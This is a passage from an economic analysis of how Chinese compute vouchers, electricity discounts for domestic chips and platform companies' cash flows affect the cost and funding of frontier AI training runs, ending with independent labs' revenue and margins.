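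Beyond its investment funds, the state could also use its telecoms operators, which buy servers from their own budgets, and its banks, which could lend far more than the funds hold. A loan would let a lab do a larger training run this year, but the lab would still pay full price for every chip and have to repay the bank out of later revenue.

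## Compute vouchers and cheap electricity

Compute vouchers are local-government grants that pay part of a company's bill for rented computing power. Electricity discounts cut the power bills of data centres that use Chinese chips. Unlike a share purchase or a loan, either subsidy can lower the cost of a developer's next FLOP.

### How a voucher works

Shenzhen's scheme is one of the most generous. A company, university or research institute in the city signs a contract to rent compute from an approved seller, then applies to the city's technology bureau, 深圳市科技创新局 (2025), for a voucher. It must rent at least 500,000 yuan ($74,000) of compute a year to train AI models or test them during training. The voucher covers up to half of the bill, or up to 60% for a company less than a year old. No user can get more than 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) a year. In 2024, the bureau set this cap at 3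 million yuan, or 2 million for larger companies. The bureau stops issuing vouchers when its annual budget runs out.

The user pays the rest of the bill. After delivering the compute, the seller redeems the voucher at the bureau by submitting it with invoices and usage records. In a round that closed in April 2026, 深圳市科技创新局 (2026) accepted claims for work that sellers had finished as early as July 2024, so some may have waited more than a year and a half for payment.

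In Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the south-east of the capital, users pay the full bill for compute and then claim a refund. For compute used between January and June 2026, companies could apply only from 31 August, under 北京经济技术开发区's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026). Experts then review each application, and an outside auditor checks the accounts. For a developer that puts its chance of approval at 50%, E-Town's 30% voucher has an expected value of 15%.

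Several rules exclude the compute that the largest developers use:

- Vouchers cover only compute rented from an unrelated company, so ByteDance and Alibaba get nothing for training in their own data centres.
- Beijing's city government counts two companies as unrelated only if neither owns any part of the other, according to 北京市经济和信息化局's *算力券政策申报说明*. China Mobile recently became a shareholder in Moonshot, so Moonshot probably couldn't claim for capacity it rents from China Mobile.
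- Sellers in Shenzhen need a Chinese telecoms licence, a base in the city and computing power equal to about 300 H100s, under the bureau's 深圳市科技创新局 (2025) guide for sellers. An ordinary overseas data centre wouldn't qualify.
- An approved seller can't hold vouchers itself, according to 深圳市科技创新局's *2026年度深圳市训力券形式审查要点*. A cloud company therefore has to choose between selling to voucher holders and claiming for compute it rents from others.

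### Rates, caps and budgets

Other cities have similar schemes with different limits. The Beijing city government's scheme has four tracks, and a company can apply for only one. The most generous is for research institutes working on subjects such as robotics and AI for science. Another is for companies with large projects and requires compute contracts totaling at least 20 million yuan. The remaining two pay up to 1 million yuan for open-source projects and up to 300,000 yuan for newly registered models.

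The table adds Hangzhou and Wenzhou, a smaller city in the same province. Hangzhou's figures come from 杭州市人民政府办公厅's *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施* (2024), Wenzhou's from 温州市人民政府办公室's *温州市加快人工智能创新发展的若干政策举措（2025—2027年）* (2025), and Shanghai's from 上海市经济信息化委's *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025). Shenzhen's budget comes from MERICS. The third column shows the bill at which a company reaches the cap.

| Scheme | Share of bill | Cap per user | Bill at the cap | Total budget |
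|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 50% | 10 million yuan | 20 million yuan | Up to 500 million yuan a year |
| Beijing, research institutes | 50% | 30 million yuan | 60 million yuan | Not stated |
| Beijing, large projects | 20% | 5 million yuan | 25 million yuan | Not stated |
| Beijing E-Town | 30% | 20 million yuan | 67 million yuan | 100 million yuan a year |
| Hangzhou | 30% for domestic compute, 20% for other | 8 million yuan | 27 million or 40 million yuan | 250 million yuan a year |
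| Wenzhou | 30% for domestic compute, 10% for other | 500,000 yuan | 1.7 million or 5 million yuan | Not stated |
| Shanghai | Up to 30% | Not stated | Not applicable | 600 million yuan |

The four budgets in the table add up to 1.45 billion yuan, or about $214 million. Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to spend $140 billion to $165 billion a year on capital investment in 2026 and 2027, according to Caixin Global (2026). The vouchers are worth about 0.15% of that. If all the other local governments together budgeted ten times as much as these four, the total would still be less than 2%.

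These are budgets, and it is harder to establish how much cities have paid out. *警惕算力招商内卷* (王, 朱 and 陆, 2026), an investigation for the state magazine Liaowang, describes a manufacturing city in the Yangtze delta that copied its neighbours' scheme although local companies needed little compute. The city couldn't give all its vouchers away. In Shenzhen, by contrast, fifty users each claiming the maximum would exhaust the budget, and in E-Town five would.

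### Why the cap matters

Suppose a city pays 30% of a company's compute bill, up to 10 million yuan. A company that rents 20 million yuan of compute gets 6 million yuan. The city would also pay 300,000 yuan of the next million, so the voucher cuts the company's marginal price by 30%.

A company that rents 500 million yuan of compute gets 10 million yuan in vouchers, or 2% of its bill. It reached the cap at 33 million yuan of spending, so the voucher is effectively a lump sum, and the company pays full price for any more compute.

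If the two companies have fixed budgets, the small one can rent 43% more compute and the large one 2% more. If they instead maximise profit, with θ = 0.3, the small one rents 66% more and the large one rents the same amount as before.

Frontier developers are in the same position as the large company. In April 2026 a server with eight B300 chips rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month, so a developer would reach Shenzhen's cap by renting about 35 servers for three months. That costs $3 million, or 3% of the $100 million plan in the earlier examples. If the price of compute doubled, the developer would need another $100 million to keep its run the same size, but Shenzhen's largest voucher is worth $1.5 million.

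Beijing's track for large projects affects an even narrower range of spending. A contract must be worth at least 20 million yuan to qualify, and the subsidy reaches its cap at 25 million, so only a company whose bill falls between those figures pays less for its next unit of compute.

Shanghai could be an exception, because its 2025 measures set a maximum subsidy rate but no cap per company. The overall budget is still a limit, since a 30% subsidy on a $100 million run (about 680 million yuan) would take about 200 million yuan, a third of the total. The city is unlikely to spend that much on one run, because its policy is to help companies early and while they are small. The city and its districts can together pay a young company's entire rent for up to a year.

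### Cheaper electricity for domestic chips

A discount on electricity applies to every kilowatt-hour, so it lowers the cost of the next FLOP even for the largest data centres. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting large data centres' power bills by up to half. Only data centres running on Chinese chips qualified, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The beneficiaries included ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development*.

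The companies had complained to regulators about their electricity costs. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Beijing had banned certain Nvidia chips, which use less power than their Chinese counterparts.

Sources differ on how much more power Chinese chips need for the same computation. TechChannel News' *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption* puts it at 30% to 50% more than Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. With electricity at half price, powering a computation on the Chinese chips would then cost 65% to 75% as much as powering it on an H20 at the full electricity price. Wccftech instead describes the Chinese chips as 30% to 50% less power-efficient, which means they need 43% to 100% more power and their electricity would cost 71% to 100% as much. In either case, a 50%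 discount offsets the full cost of the extra power.

But electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a chip costs $15,000, lasts four years, draws 1 kilowatt all the time and pays 6 cents per kilowatt-hour:

- The hardware costs $3,750 a year.
- The electricity costs $526 a year (8,760 hours at 6 cents).
- The total is about $4,280, and halving the tariff saves $263, or 6%.

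Halving the electricity tariff would save 6%, lowering the cost of useful compute on domestic chips from 2.5 to about 2.35 times the American level. Free electricity would lower it only to 2.2 times. With the halved tariff, a developer on a fixed budget could do a training run 6.5% larger, an increase that frontier runs make in about two weeks.

Rising chip prices have since made the discount less important. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting about $37,000 for its Ascend 950DT. If a chip at that price drew 1 kilowatt, halving the tariff would save less than 3%. It is unclear how many data centres got the full 50%, or whether the provinces kept the discount through 2026. The accounts all come from the Financial Times report, which Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* describes as based on unnamed sources.

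### Who keeps the subsidy when chips are scarce

Even when a developer receives a subsidy, the money may end up with the owner of the servers it rents. Suppose a city has 1,000 servers, all rented out at 100,000 yuan a month each, and the government starts paying 30% of every tenant's rent. The tenants now want more servers than there are, and they bid the rent up to about 143,000 yuan. The government pays 43,000 of that, and the tenant still pays 100,000. The owners collect the whole subsidy, and the tenants have no more compute than before.

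If the supply of compute can grow, tenants keep part of the subsidy. Let ε be the price elasticity of supply, the percentage increase in the quantity offered when the price rises by 1%, and let δ be the price elasticity of demand without its minus sign. For a small subsidy in a competitive market, the tenants' share is ε/(ε+δ), and the quantity rises by the subsidy rate times εδ/(ε+δ).

| Elasticity of supply | Elasticity of demand | Developers' share | Extra compute from a 10% subsidy |
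|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | -0.5 | 17% | 0.8% |
| 1 | -0.5 | 67% | 3.3% |
| 1 | -0.1 | 91% | 0.9% |

In the last row, strategic demand barely responds to price. The developers would have bought nearly as much compute without the subsidy, so they keep almost all of the money.

The supply of Nvidia's chips was probably close to the top of the table. A subsidy can't increase the supply of chips that both governments block. Tencent's capital expenditure rose by only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, and missed its target. *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂 关键是要把算力资源用好* (杨, 2026) reports the explanation given by Tencent's president, Martin Lau, that the company had wanted to buy chips but for a long time couldn't get them.

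The example assumes that every tenant has a voucher, but real vouchers cover only a tiny part of the market, too little to move rents much across the country. The companies that hold them therefore probably keep most of the money. They can then outbid companies without vouchers for the same servers, which moves compute from one company to another without adding any. Beijing requires the price in each contract to match the market, to keep sellers from charging voucher holders more than other customers.

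A developer that rents from a state-owned computing centre can gain more than the value of its voucher. A manager at one such company told 王 and colleagues that the government wanted cheap compute to attract businesses, and that private operators wouldn't provide it. Subsidies went only to the users. His company's income covered its running costs but not the depreciation of its hardware, so its customers received a voucher and also paid rent below the full cost. But he was describing centres that local governments build to attract companies, and a frontier lab would not find a large cluster of Nvidia's chips there.

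The electricity discount goes to the data centre's owner. A platform company that owns its data centre gets the saving directly, but a lab that rents gets it only if the owner lowers the rent.

Chipmakers can also capture some of the savings by raising prices. In the illustration, halving the electricity tariff saves $1,050 over a chip's four-year life, so the chipmaker could raise its price by 7% and leave the buyer no worse off. Huawei reportedly raised the price of its Ascend 950PR by almost three times that percentage within weeks, partly because supply was tight. Chinese chip designers compete for the same limited advanced manufacturing capacity at SMIC, and MERICS found in 2025 that Huawei had access to up to 70% of it.

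### Larger training runs or a market for Chinese chips

The electricity discount is plainly meant to sell Chinese chips, since a data centre that uses Nvidia's gets no discount. The vouchers favour Chinese chips less consistently. Hangzhou and Wenzhou pay a larger share of the bill for domestic compute, and Shanghai offers up to 10% of the cost of building domestic computing facilities. Beijing won't pay for hardware that national authorities consider insecure or advise against using. But Shanghai evidently expects claims for American chips too, because the audit template from 上海市经济信息化委 (2026) lists Nvidia's A100 and H100 alongside Huawei's Ascend 910B.

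The extra subsidy for domestic compute is too small to change many decisions. In Wenzhou, a company pays 70% of the bill for domestic compute and 90% for other compute, so domestic compute is cheaper only if its pre-subsidy price is less than 1.29 times the alternative's. In Hangzhou, the limit is 1.14 times. At the working values, domestic compute costs about 1.6 times as much as licensed H200s and 2.5 times as much as a B300 server rented in China in April 2026, so a company that could get either would still have chosen Nvidia.

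The vouchers seem designed mainly to spread AI use and attract companies. Shanghai's 2026 notice lists finance, education, health care, tourism and one-person start-ups among the fields it supports. Yicai Global (2026) reported that in July the city added subsidies of up to 40 million yuan for companies that rent compute for industrial models and AI agents. 上海市数据局 (2026) cites a national campaign to make compute affordable for small and medium-sized businesses.

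Shanghai's notice includes a worked example of how applicants should record their usage, in which a company rents 128 Nvidia A800 chips for ninety days. The $100 million run would need about 23,000 H100s for the same period, or 180 times as many chips.

Some cities also use vouchers to lure companies from one another. A software company in Jiangsu told 王 and colleagues that it set up a joint venture in Shanghai because the city offered compute subsidies and help finding a supplier. An official elsewhere worried that companies were opening branches just to collect the money. A company that moves to Shanghai for a voucher adds to the city's AI industry without increasing China's total compute.

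A bigger market for domestic chips could eventually support larger training runs, if chipmakers invest the extra revenue in new capacity. Until that capacity exists, the factories and hospitals that use subsidised compute compete with the labs for the same chips.

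## How far the platform companies can pay from their own cash

Vouchers don't cover training in a company's own data centres, so ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu pay for most of their compute themselves. Their profits from advertising, games and shopping are far larger than any city's voucher budget. A developer that insists on a certain level of capability will pay whatever a training run costs until its money runs out. Tencent was far from that point in 2025, but by the third quarter of 2026, Tencent and Alibaba were both spending more cash than they took in.

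### Spending since 2024

Tencent's capital expenditure barely grew in 2025, according to its *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026). Reuters' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* (2026) reports that this spending then reached 84.7 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 and 81.4 billion in the third quarter alone, more than in all of 2025. Alibaba's financial year ends in March, and its yearly totals come from *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. ByteDance is private, so its figures come from people who described its plans to Bloomberg, whose report The Straits Times carried.

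| Company | Two years ago | Last year | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 76.8 billion yuan in 2024 | 79.2 billion in 2025 | 166.1 billion, January to September |
| Alibaba | 86 billion yuan, year to March 2025 | 126 billion, year to March 2026 | 118.2 billion, April to September |
| ByteDance | Not published | About $25 billion in 2025 | 400–500 billion yuan ($59–73 billion) under discussion |

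Baidu is much smaller. Its capital expenditure nearly tripled to 11.4 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, according to Caixin Global, but its revenue was shrinking. Lee (2026), in *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, puts its profit for that quarter at 2.3 billion yuan, a fifth of its capital expenditure.

Some of the increase reflects higher prices. Chan reports in *Alibaba quarterly profit drops 75% as AI investment spending grows* that Alibaba attributed a 75% rise in capital expenditure in the June quarter partly to more expensive chip components, along with the timing of its purchases and extra capacity for AI agents. The company didn't say how much each contributed. If component prices had raised the price of its equipment by 20%, for example, the quantity it bought would have risen by 46%.

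### Where Tencent's cash went

Tencent's operating cash flow, the cash its business brings in before capital expenditure, was 85.3 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, according to Jiemian's *Tencent's profit jumps nearly 20% in Q3*. A year later it was only 2.6 billion, according to am730's *騰訊第三季純利升0.8% 資本開支按年擴大逾5倍*. Over the same year, Tencent went from having 102.4 billion yuan more cash than debt to having 13.7 billion yuan more debt than cash, according to HK01's *騰訊料AI算力受限礙模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落 ADR收挫3%* (2026).

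| Tencent, billion yuan | Capital expenditure | Operating cash flow | Net cash at end of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 13.0 | 85.3 | 102.4 |
| October–December 2025 | 19.6 | 66.5 | 107.1 |
| January–March 2026 | 31.9 | 101.4 | 146.9 |
| April–June 2026 | 52.8 | 52.7 | 58.2 |
| July–September 2026 | 81.4 | 2.6 | -13.7 |

Tencent's free cash flow was negative in the second and third quarters because it had started paying for large amounts of compute in advance, and it counts those payments in operating cash flow. Second-quarter free cash flow was -13.8 billion yuan but would have been 37.6 billion without the prepayments, according to Tencent's *Announcement of the Results* (2026). Third-quarter free cash flow was -69.1 billion and would have been 16.9 billion, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). Tencent therefore prepaid 51 billion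 yuan in the second quarter and 86 billion in the third. Without those payments, operating cash flow would have been 104 billion and 89 billion, at least as much as a year earlier.

Tencent's prepayments are probably for rented capacity, since a company would normally record a purchase of servers as investment. That makes capital expenditure a poor measure of what Tencent spends on compute. In the third quarter it paid 65 billion yuan for capital expenditure (it doesn't always pay in the quarter in which it records a purchase) and 86 billion in advance for compute. Together these came to 151 billion yuan, or 73% of its revenue. Some of this is for compute that Tencent will use later, and sellers in a tight market can demand money up front, so the quarter may overstate its normal spending.

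Tencent still has plenty to draw on. At the end of June it held 511 billion yuan in cash and deposits against 453 billion of debt, and its stakes in listed companies were worth 487 billion. The stakes had been worth 801 billion nine months earlier, so they are not a dependable reserve. Tencent can also free up cash by returning less to shareholders. In 2025 it spent about 73 billion yuan on share buybacks, nearly as much as on capital expenditure. In the first half of 2026 it spent 21 billion on buybacks, down from 34 billion a year earlier.

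Tencent could keep going for some time by borrowing. Its adjusted EBITDA, a rough measure of cash earnings before interest, tax and investment, was 181 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. If every quarter used as much cash as the third, its net debt would equal a year of those earnings after about five more quarters. A company as profitable as Tencent could probably carry that much debt, but it couldn't keep adding to it at the same rate for long.

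### Alibaba and ByteDance

Alibaba's free cash flow turned negative earlier. It fell from 13.7 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2024 to -21.8 billion a year later, which Alibaba (2025) attributed to cloud infrastructure and quick commerce (delivering meals and groceries within the hour). It fell to -44.7 billion in the June quarter of 2026, according to Alibaba (2026), and was -34.5 billion in the September quarter. Alibaba's cash and liquid investments dropped from 574 to 475 billion yuan in the nine months to June.

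In August Alibaba sold new shares for about $10.2 billion, or 68 billion yuan, which covers 86% of the cash it lost over the June and September quarters. By 19 November its shares had fallen about 40% since the start of the year, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*, so selling shares again to buy the same number of chips would dilute existing shareholders more.

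Alibaba's executives have sent mixed signals about how much the company will spend. The Business Times' *Alibaba’s revenue climbs 9% in testament to China’s AI boom* reports that chief executive Eddie Wu puts growth in AI ahead of short-term profit and will spend well beyond an earlier three-year budget of 380 billion yuan. Alibaba has also been selling businesses it considers peripheral, including a games unit. But in November its finance chief, Toby Xu, said the company was aiming for positive free cash flow, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings* (2026). That aim limits how much Alibaba can spend, though the limit isn't publicly known.

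ByteDance's planned spending for 2026 exceeds its 2025 profit of roughly $50 billion by $9 billion to $23 billion. The company may have enough cash to cover part of that gap, because depreciation reduces profit without using cash. To spend the $100 billion it has discussed for 2027, twice its 2025 profit, ByteDance would need much higher earnings, a lot of debt or money from new shareholders.

### How games and shopping pay for chips

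Games and social networks provided 53% of Tencent's gross profit in 2025, and advertising provided another 20%. These older businesses cover the losses on its newer AI products, which grew from about 3 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2025 to 10.5 billion a year later. Tencent's adjusted operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 was 75.6 billion yuan, and it would have been 86.1 billion without those products.

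Tencent can run this subsidy for a while before it shows in profits, because it pays for a server at the start but spreads the cost over the server's life in its accounts. In the second quarter, it recorded capital expenditure of 52.8 billion yuan but only 9.6 billion of depreciation on property and equipment. If equipment lasts five years, each quarter of spending like the third adds about 4 billion yuan to quarterly depreciation. Four such quarters would add 16 billion, more than a fifth of Tencent's second-quarter operating profit. Shareholders who tolerate negative free cash flow now may be less patient when profits also fall.

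Some of the compute earns enough to cover its cost. Tencent credits better AI recommendations for part of the 22% rise in its advertising revenue in the second quarter, and its advertising gross margin fell by only one point despite the extra hardware. Its cloud revenue grew 35% in the third quarter. The subsidy goes to products and models that don't yet earn enough, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that nobody knows when the profits will come. Tencent has nonetheless told staff that the shift to AI is a matter of life and death, according to UDN's *騰訊自由現金流負3,000億 AI 建設大增侵蝕資金*.

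Alibaba's shopping business also helps fund its capital expenditure, but it is a less reliable source of cash. The e-commerce group made an adjusted profit of 38.9 billion yuan in the September quarter, equal to 77% of the company's capital expenditure. That profit had more than tripled in a year, mainly because Alibaba was losing less on quick commerce. Its advertising and commission revenue from merchants fell by 5%. Another price war over food delivery could therefore leave Alibaba with less money for chips, regardless of the price of compute.

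### One training run, or all the compute

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion (about 6.7 billion yuan) at American prices. At twice the American price, Tencent would need another 6.7 billion yuan, which is 8% of the cash, before prepayments, that its operations brought in during the third quarter. At four times the American price, roughly the working estimate of grey-market server prices in November 2026, it would need an extra 20 billion yuan, or 23% of that cash. Tencent could afford either amount without borrowing much.

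Tencent couldn't have paid double for all its compute out of the cash from its operations. In the second and third quarters, it spent a total of 262 billion yuan on capital expenditure and compute prepayments, including some for land, offices and other items. Its operations brought in 193 billion yuan before the prepayments. At twice the price, the same purchases would have taken another 262 billion.

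A platform company can protect its largest training run by cutting its other uses of compute. Tencent did something like this in 2025, when it kept scarce AI chips for itself and rented fewer to cloud customers. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said that the services behind most of its cloud growth can run on domestic chips, according to HK01. Running them on those chips would leave more of Tencent's Nvidia chips for training.

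Absorbing a doubled price will take more cash each year if frontier training costs keep growing at their recent rate. Two years later, the doubling would add 82 billion yuan to the cost of the equivalent run, almost all the cash that Tencent's operations generated in the third quarter before prepayments. A company that can afford the higher price may still choose a smaller run. The profit-maximising developer in the earlier example cut its run to 37% of the plan although it had money to spare.

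### What the sector totals count

Forecasts of Chinese capital expenditure in 2026 range from $70 billion to $165 billion, mostly because the forecasters wrote at different times and counted different things.

| Forecast | Amount for 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, late 2025 | Over $70 billion | AI-related investment by the top internet companies |
| Capital Group | $118 billion | Capital spending by major technology companies |
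| Rhodium Group | $139 billion | Capital expenditure of the largest technology companies |
| Moody's | $140–165 billion | Capital expenditure of the leading technology companies |

Goldman Sachs made its forecast just after a quarter in which Tencent spent only 13 billion yuan. The Capital Group figure comes from Lee, and the Rhodium figure from a New York Times report relayed by UDN. Rhodium's $139 billion is almost certainly the same estimate as the 932 billion yuan for AI infrastructure in its September report, since the two match at 6.7 yuan to the dollar. Rhodium forecasts more than $193 billion for 2027. Moody's gives a single range for both 2026 and 2027, so its total for 2026 may be nearer the bottom of that range.

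The companies' own numbers give a similar total. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 64.7 billion yuan in the first quarter, according to Lee. If Baidu spent as much in the third quarter as in the second, and all three companies repeated their third-quarter spending in the fourth, they would spend about 483 billion yuan in the year. Adding ByteDance's 400–500 billion brings the total to 883–983 billion yuan, or $132–147 billion. Rhodium's and Moody's totals are therefore hard to reach without ByteDance.

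The totals could easily change, because about half of the money is planned spending that ByteDance could revise every quarter. They also leave out compute that companies rent and pay for from their operating budgets. Tencent alone seems to have spent 137 billion yuan ($20 billion) on rented compute in six months.

### Compared with American companies

Tencent and Google each spent about 40% of their revenue on AI infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars, Anxieties about Profit Payback Also* (2026). Google's free cash flow was -$9.1 billion. Tencent's capital expenditure had been 7% of its revenue a year earlier. Alibaba's was 19% in the latest quarter, down from 25% in the quarter before.

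The same share of revenue buys less compute in China. If Tencent pays 1.6 times the American cost on average, it would have to spend 64% of its revenue to get as much compute per dollar of sales as Google gets for 40% of its own. The gap in total spending is much wider. Moody's expects the six largest American companies to spend over $785 billion in 2026, about six times as much as their Chinese peers.

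Moody's expects American capital expenditure to match or slightly exceed operating cash flow, so the American companies are also close to the limit of their own cash. They can raise more from outside than the Chinese companies can, because their shares trade at higher multiples of earnings and they have a deeper bond market. The six have also signed or planned about $1.2 trillion of data-centre leases. Moody's thinks Chinese companies will rely more on debt, and that free cash flow could turn negative at several of them in 2026 or 2027. They start with sizeable net cash reserves, although Tencent has already used up its own.

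### Budgets after the November rule

Soon after the United States restricted overseas rentals, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic chips. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites four people familiar with the plans. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware. Alibaba plans to spend more on chips from T-Head, its design unit. ByteDance plans to spend more on its own chips and will keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon. None of the three companies had settled the amounts, because they didn't know how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

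The same money will buy less compute. At the working values used earlier, rented Nvidia compute cost 1.1 times the American level and domestic compute 2.5 times. If Tencent moves half of a 30 billion yuan budget from rented Nvidia compute to domestic chips, it gets 28% less useful compute.

Accounts differ on Tencent's total budget. On 18 November its executives told investors that capital expenditure was at its peak, would stay around that level in the fourth quarter and through 2027, and would ease in 2028, according to HK01. One of Reuters' sources later expected overall spending in 2027 to be lower than in 2026. At the third-quarter rate, capital expenditure would be about 326 billion yuan in 2027, compared with roughly 248 billion in 2026, so the two accounts can't both be right about capital expenditure. They could both be right if the source was including rented compute, because Tencent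 prepaid for much of it in 2026 and might have little left to rent in 2027.

Alibaba's warning concerned a longer-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, which Wu had set in September, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils powerful AI chip to drive global data centre expansion*. Less than two months later, on 19 November, he said Alibaba might lower the target and reduce its overall capital expenditure. Fong writes in *Alibaba bets on T-Head chips as US closes remote AI compute loophole* that Wu expected the new rule to affect data-centre construction, and that Alibaba expects domestic chips to make up most of its new AI processors from 2027.

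### Whether price or a lack of chips explains the cuts

If Tencent spends less in 2027 because compute has become more expensive, its demand is quite sensitive to price, with an elasticity below -1. Suppose its average cost of compute rises from 1.6 to 2.5 times the American level and its spending falls by 10%. It would then buy 58% as much compute as before, an elasticity of about -1.2.

The same test applies to Alibaba's target. If each gigawatt costs 56% more to build and equip, cutting the target from 20 gigawatts to 15 would still raise total spending by 17%. The higher price alone would shrink the budget only if Alibaba cut the target below 12.8 gigawatts. Compute could fall by a larger percentage than gigawatts, because Huawei's systems need more than twice as much power as Nvidia's for the same computation.

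If the companies can't get the chips, a smaller budget is not evidence that they are sensitive to price. They keep the money, as Tencent did in 2025 when it couldn't buy all the chips it wanted. In the third quarter of that year, its capital expenditure fell 24% from a year earlier, while it still had free cash flow of 58.5 billion yuan (Tencent, 2025). Its spending then rose sixfold within a year.

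A lack of chips is also the better explanation for late 2026, at least at Tencent. Reuters' sources said domestic production couldn't keep up with demand. SMIC has limited room to expand, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers. Lau told investors that Tencent could no longer offer high-end graphics chips abroad but could still build other kinds of capacity there. Money probably matters too at Alibaba, because it was already selling shares and businesses before the rule appeared.

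Tencent's 2027 accounts should help show whether chip supply or price is limiting its purchases. If it can't get enough chips, its free cash flow should recover and it may buy back more shares, as in 2025. If it finds the chips too expensive, suppliers should have some left to sell. But this distinction may not last, because three of China's richest companies are about to bid for the same domestic chips. While factories can't make more, any extra money the companies spend will mostly raise the price.

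## Independent labs and the limits of outside capital

Tencent could use a single quarter's cash to pay four times the American price for a $1 billion training run. The independent labs don't have that much cash, so they pay for compute with revenue from their models, money from venture funds and corporate investors, the proceeds of share listings, and credit from the cloud companies that rent them servers. Only revenue doesn't require an investor or lender to agree, and in 2026 it was far smaller than what the labs raised.

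### What the labs earn

In September 2026 Rhodium compared the annualised recurring revenue of Chinese and American developers. Annualised recurring revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve (Exame, 2026). Seven Chinese developers had a combined $10.7 billion, about a tenth of the total for OpenAI and Anthropic. ByteDance and Alibaba accounted for $6.4 billion and the four independent labs for $3.9 billion. The table combines figures from Exame, a Brazilian business magazine, and 凤凰网. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers.

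| Developer | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | 163 | About 45% |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | Not stated | 18% |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | 50 | Not stated |
| Zhipu | $1.6 billion | 46 | 26% |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 34 | Not stated |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 21 | About 65% |

Annualised revenue overstates what a fast-growing company has earned. Zhipu's rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. If it grew at a steady monthly rate, Zhipu earned about $365 million over those eight months, less than a quarter of the August figure. But Rhodium's data stop in the summer, and some of these companies have grown since. Zhipu told investors in September that its annualised revenue had reached $1.8 billion, and it expects $3 billion by the end of the year, according to Finance.ua's *Все китайские ИИ-компании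 вместе зарабатывают в 10 раз меньше*.

The valuation ratios also depend on timing. DeepSeek's ratio of 163 implies a valuation of about $82 billion, roughly what it sought in its second funding round. At its first-round valuation of $52 billion, the ratio would be 104. Rhodium called the valuations of DeepSeek and Moonshot exorbitant relative to their revenue. At ratios like these, investors are paying almost entirely for expected growth, so the amount a lab can raise can fall sharply if investors become less optimistic.

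### Low prices and open models

The labs' revenue is low mainly because they charge so little. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many developers' models, Chinese models handle 46.4% of the text and Anthropic's handle 14.8%, but Anthropic receives more than half of the money. For the same amount of text, it earns at least three times as much as the Chinese models. According to Rhodium figures reported by Expansión, a typical task costs 4 to 50 cents on a Chinese model and $2 to $4 on an Anthropic model.

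Many Chinese models are open, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run them without paying the developer. Moonshot has discussed sharing revenue from its open models with Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

Open models make it harder for a lab to pass on the cost of compute. If a Chinese lab pays 2.5 times the American price for compute and raises its own prices to match, a company running the same model in an American data centre can charge less. This matters most to labs that sell abroad. MiniMax earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside China, while Zhipu earned 9.8%, according to Epoch AI.

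Liang Wenfeng discussed this limit with DeepSeek's investors in May. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institution that invested in DeepSeek has since confirmed the leaked transcript of the discussion. Liang said DeepSeek sets the price of its API, the service that lets customers' software use its models, so that a newly bought server pays for itself in ten months. At that price, he said, outside companies can't make money by running DeepSeek's models themselves, though they could if DeepSeek charged far more.

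Liang said that, within that limit, doubling the price would make little difference to how much customers use, and cutting it would attract little extra use. This would put η, the elasticity of final demand, close to zero, well below the range of 0.2 to 0.7 in the energy-modelling study.

DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75% and made the cut permanent. The Decoder's *DeepSeek needs more cash* credits the company's low prices with its rapid growth among American businesses. Rivals are cutting their prices too. Liang may be right about a price rise across the whole market, but a lab that raises its prices alone would probably lose customers.

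### Thin margins and the training run

Zhipu's gross margin was 50% in the first half of 2025, mostly thanks to models it installed on customers' premises, according to China Innovation Watch. A year later it was 26%. One likely reason is that more customers now use Zhipu's models over the internet, so Zhipu has to supply the compute.

If compute is the only direct cost of serving customers, the rise in compute prices that would eliminate gross margin is 22% for MiniMax, 35% for Zhipu, 82% for DeepSeek and 186% for Anthropic.

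This changes the fixed-budget rule, which assumed that the developer bought only a training run. Suppose a lab has MiniMax's revenue and margin, and $1 billion from investors to spend this year. Serving customers costs $656 million, which leaves $1,144 million of its revenue and funding for training. If the price of compute doubles and the lab keeps the same prices and customers, its serving costs rise to $1,312 million. The remaining $488 million buys only 21% of the planned training compute, an elasticity of -2.2.

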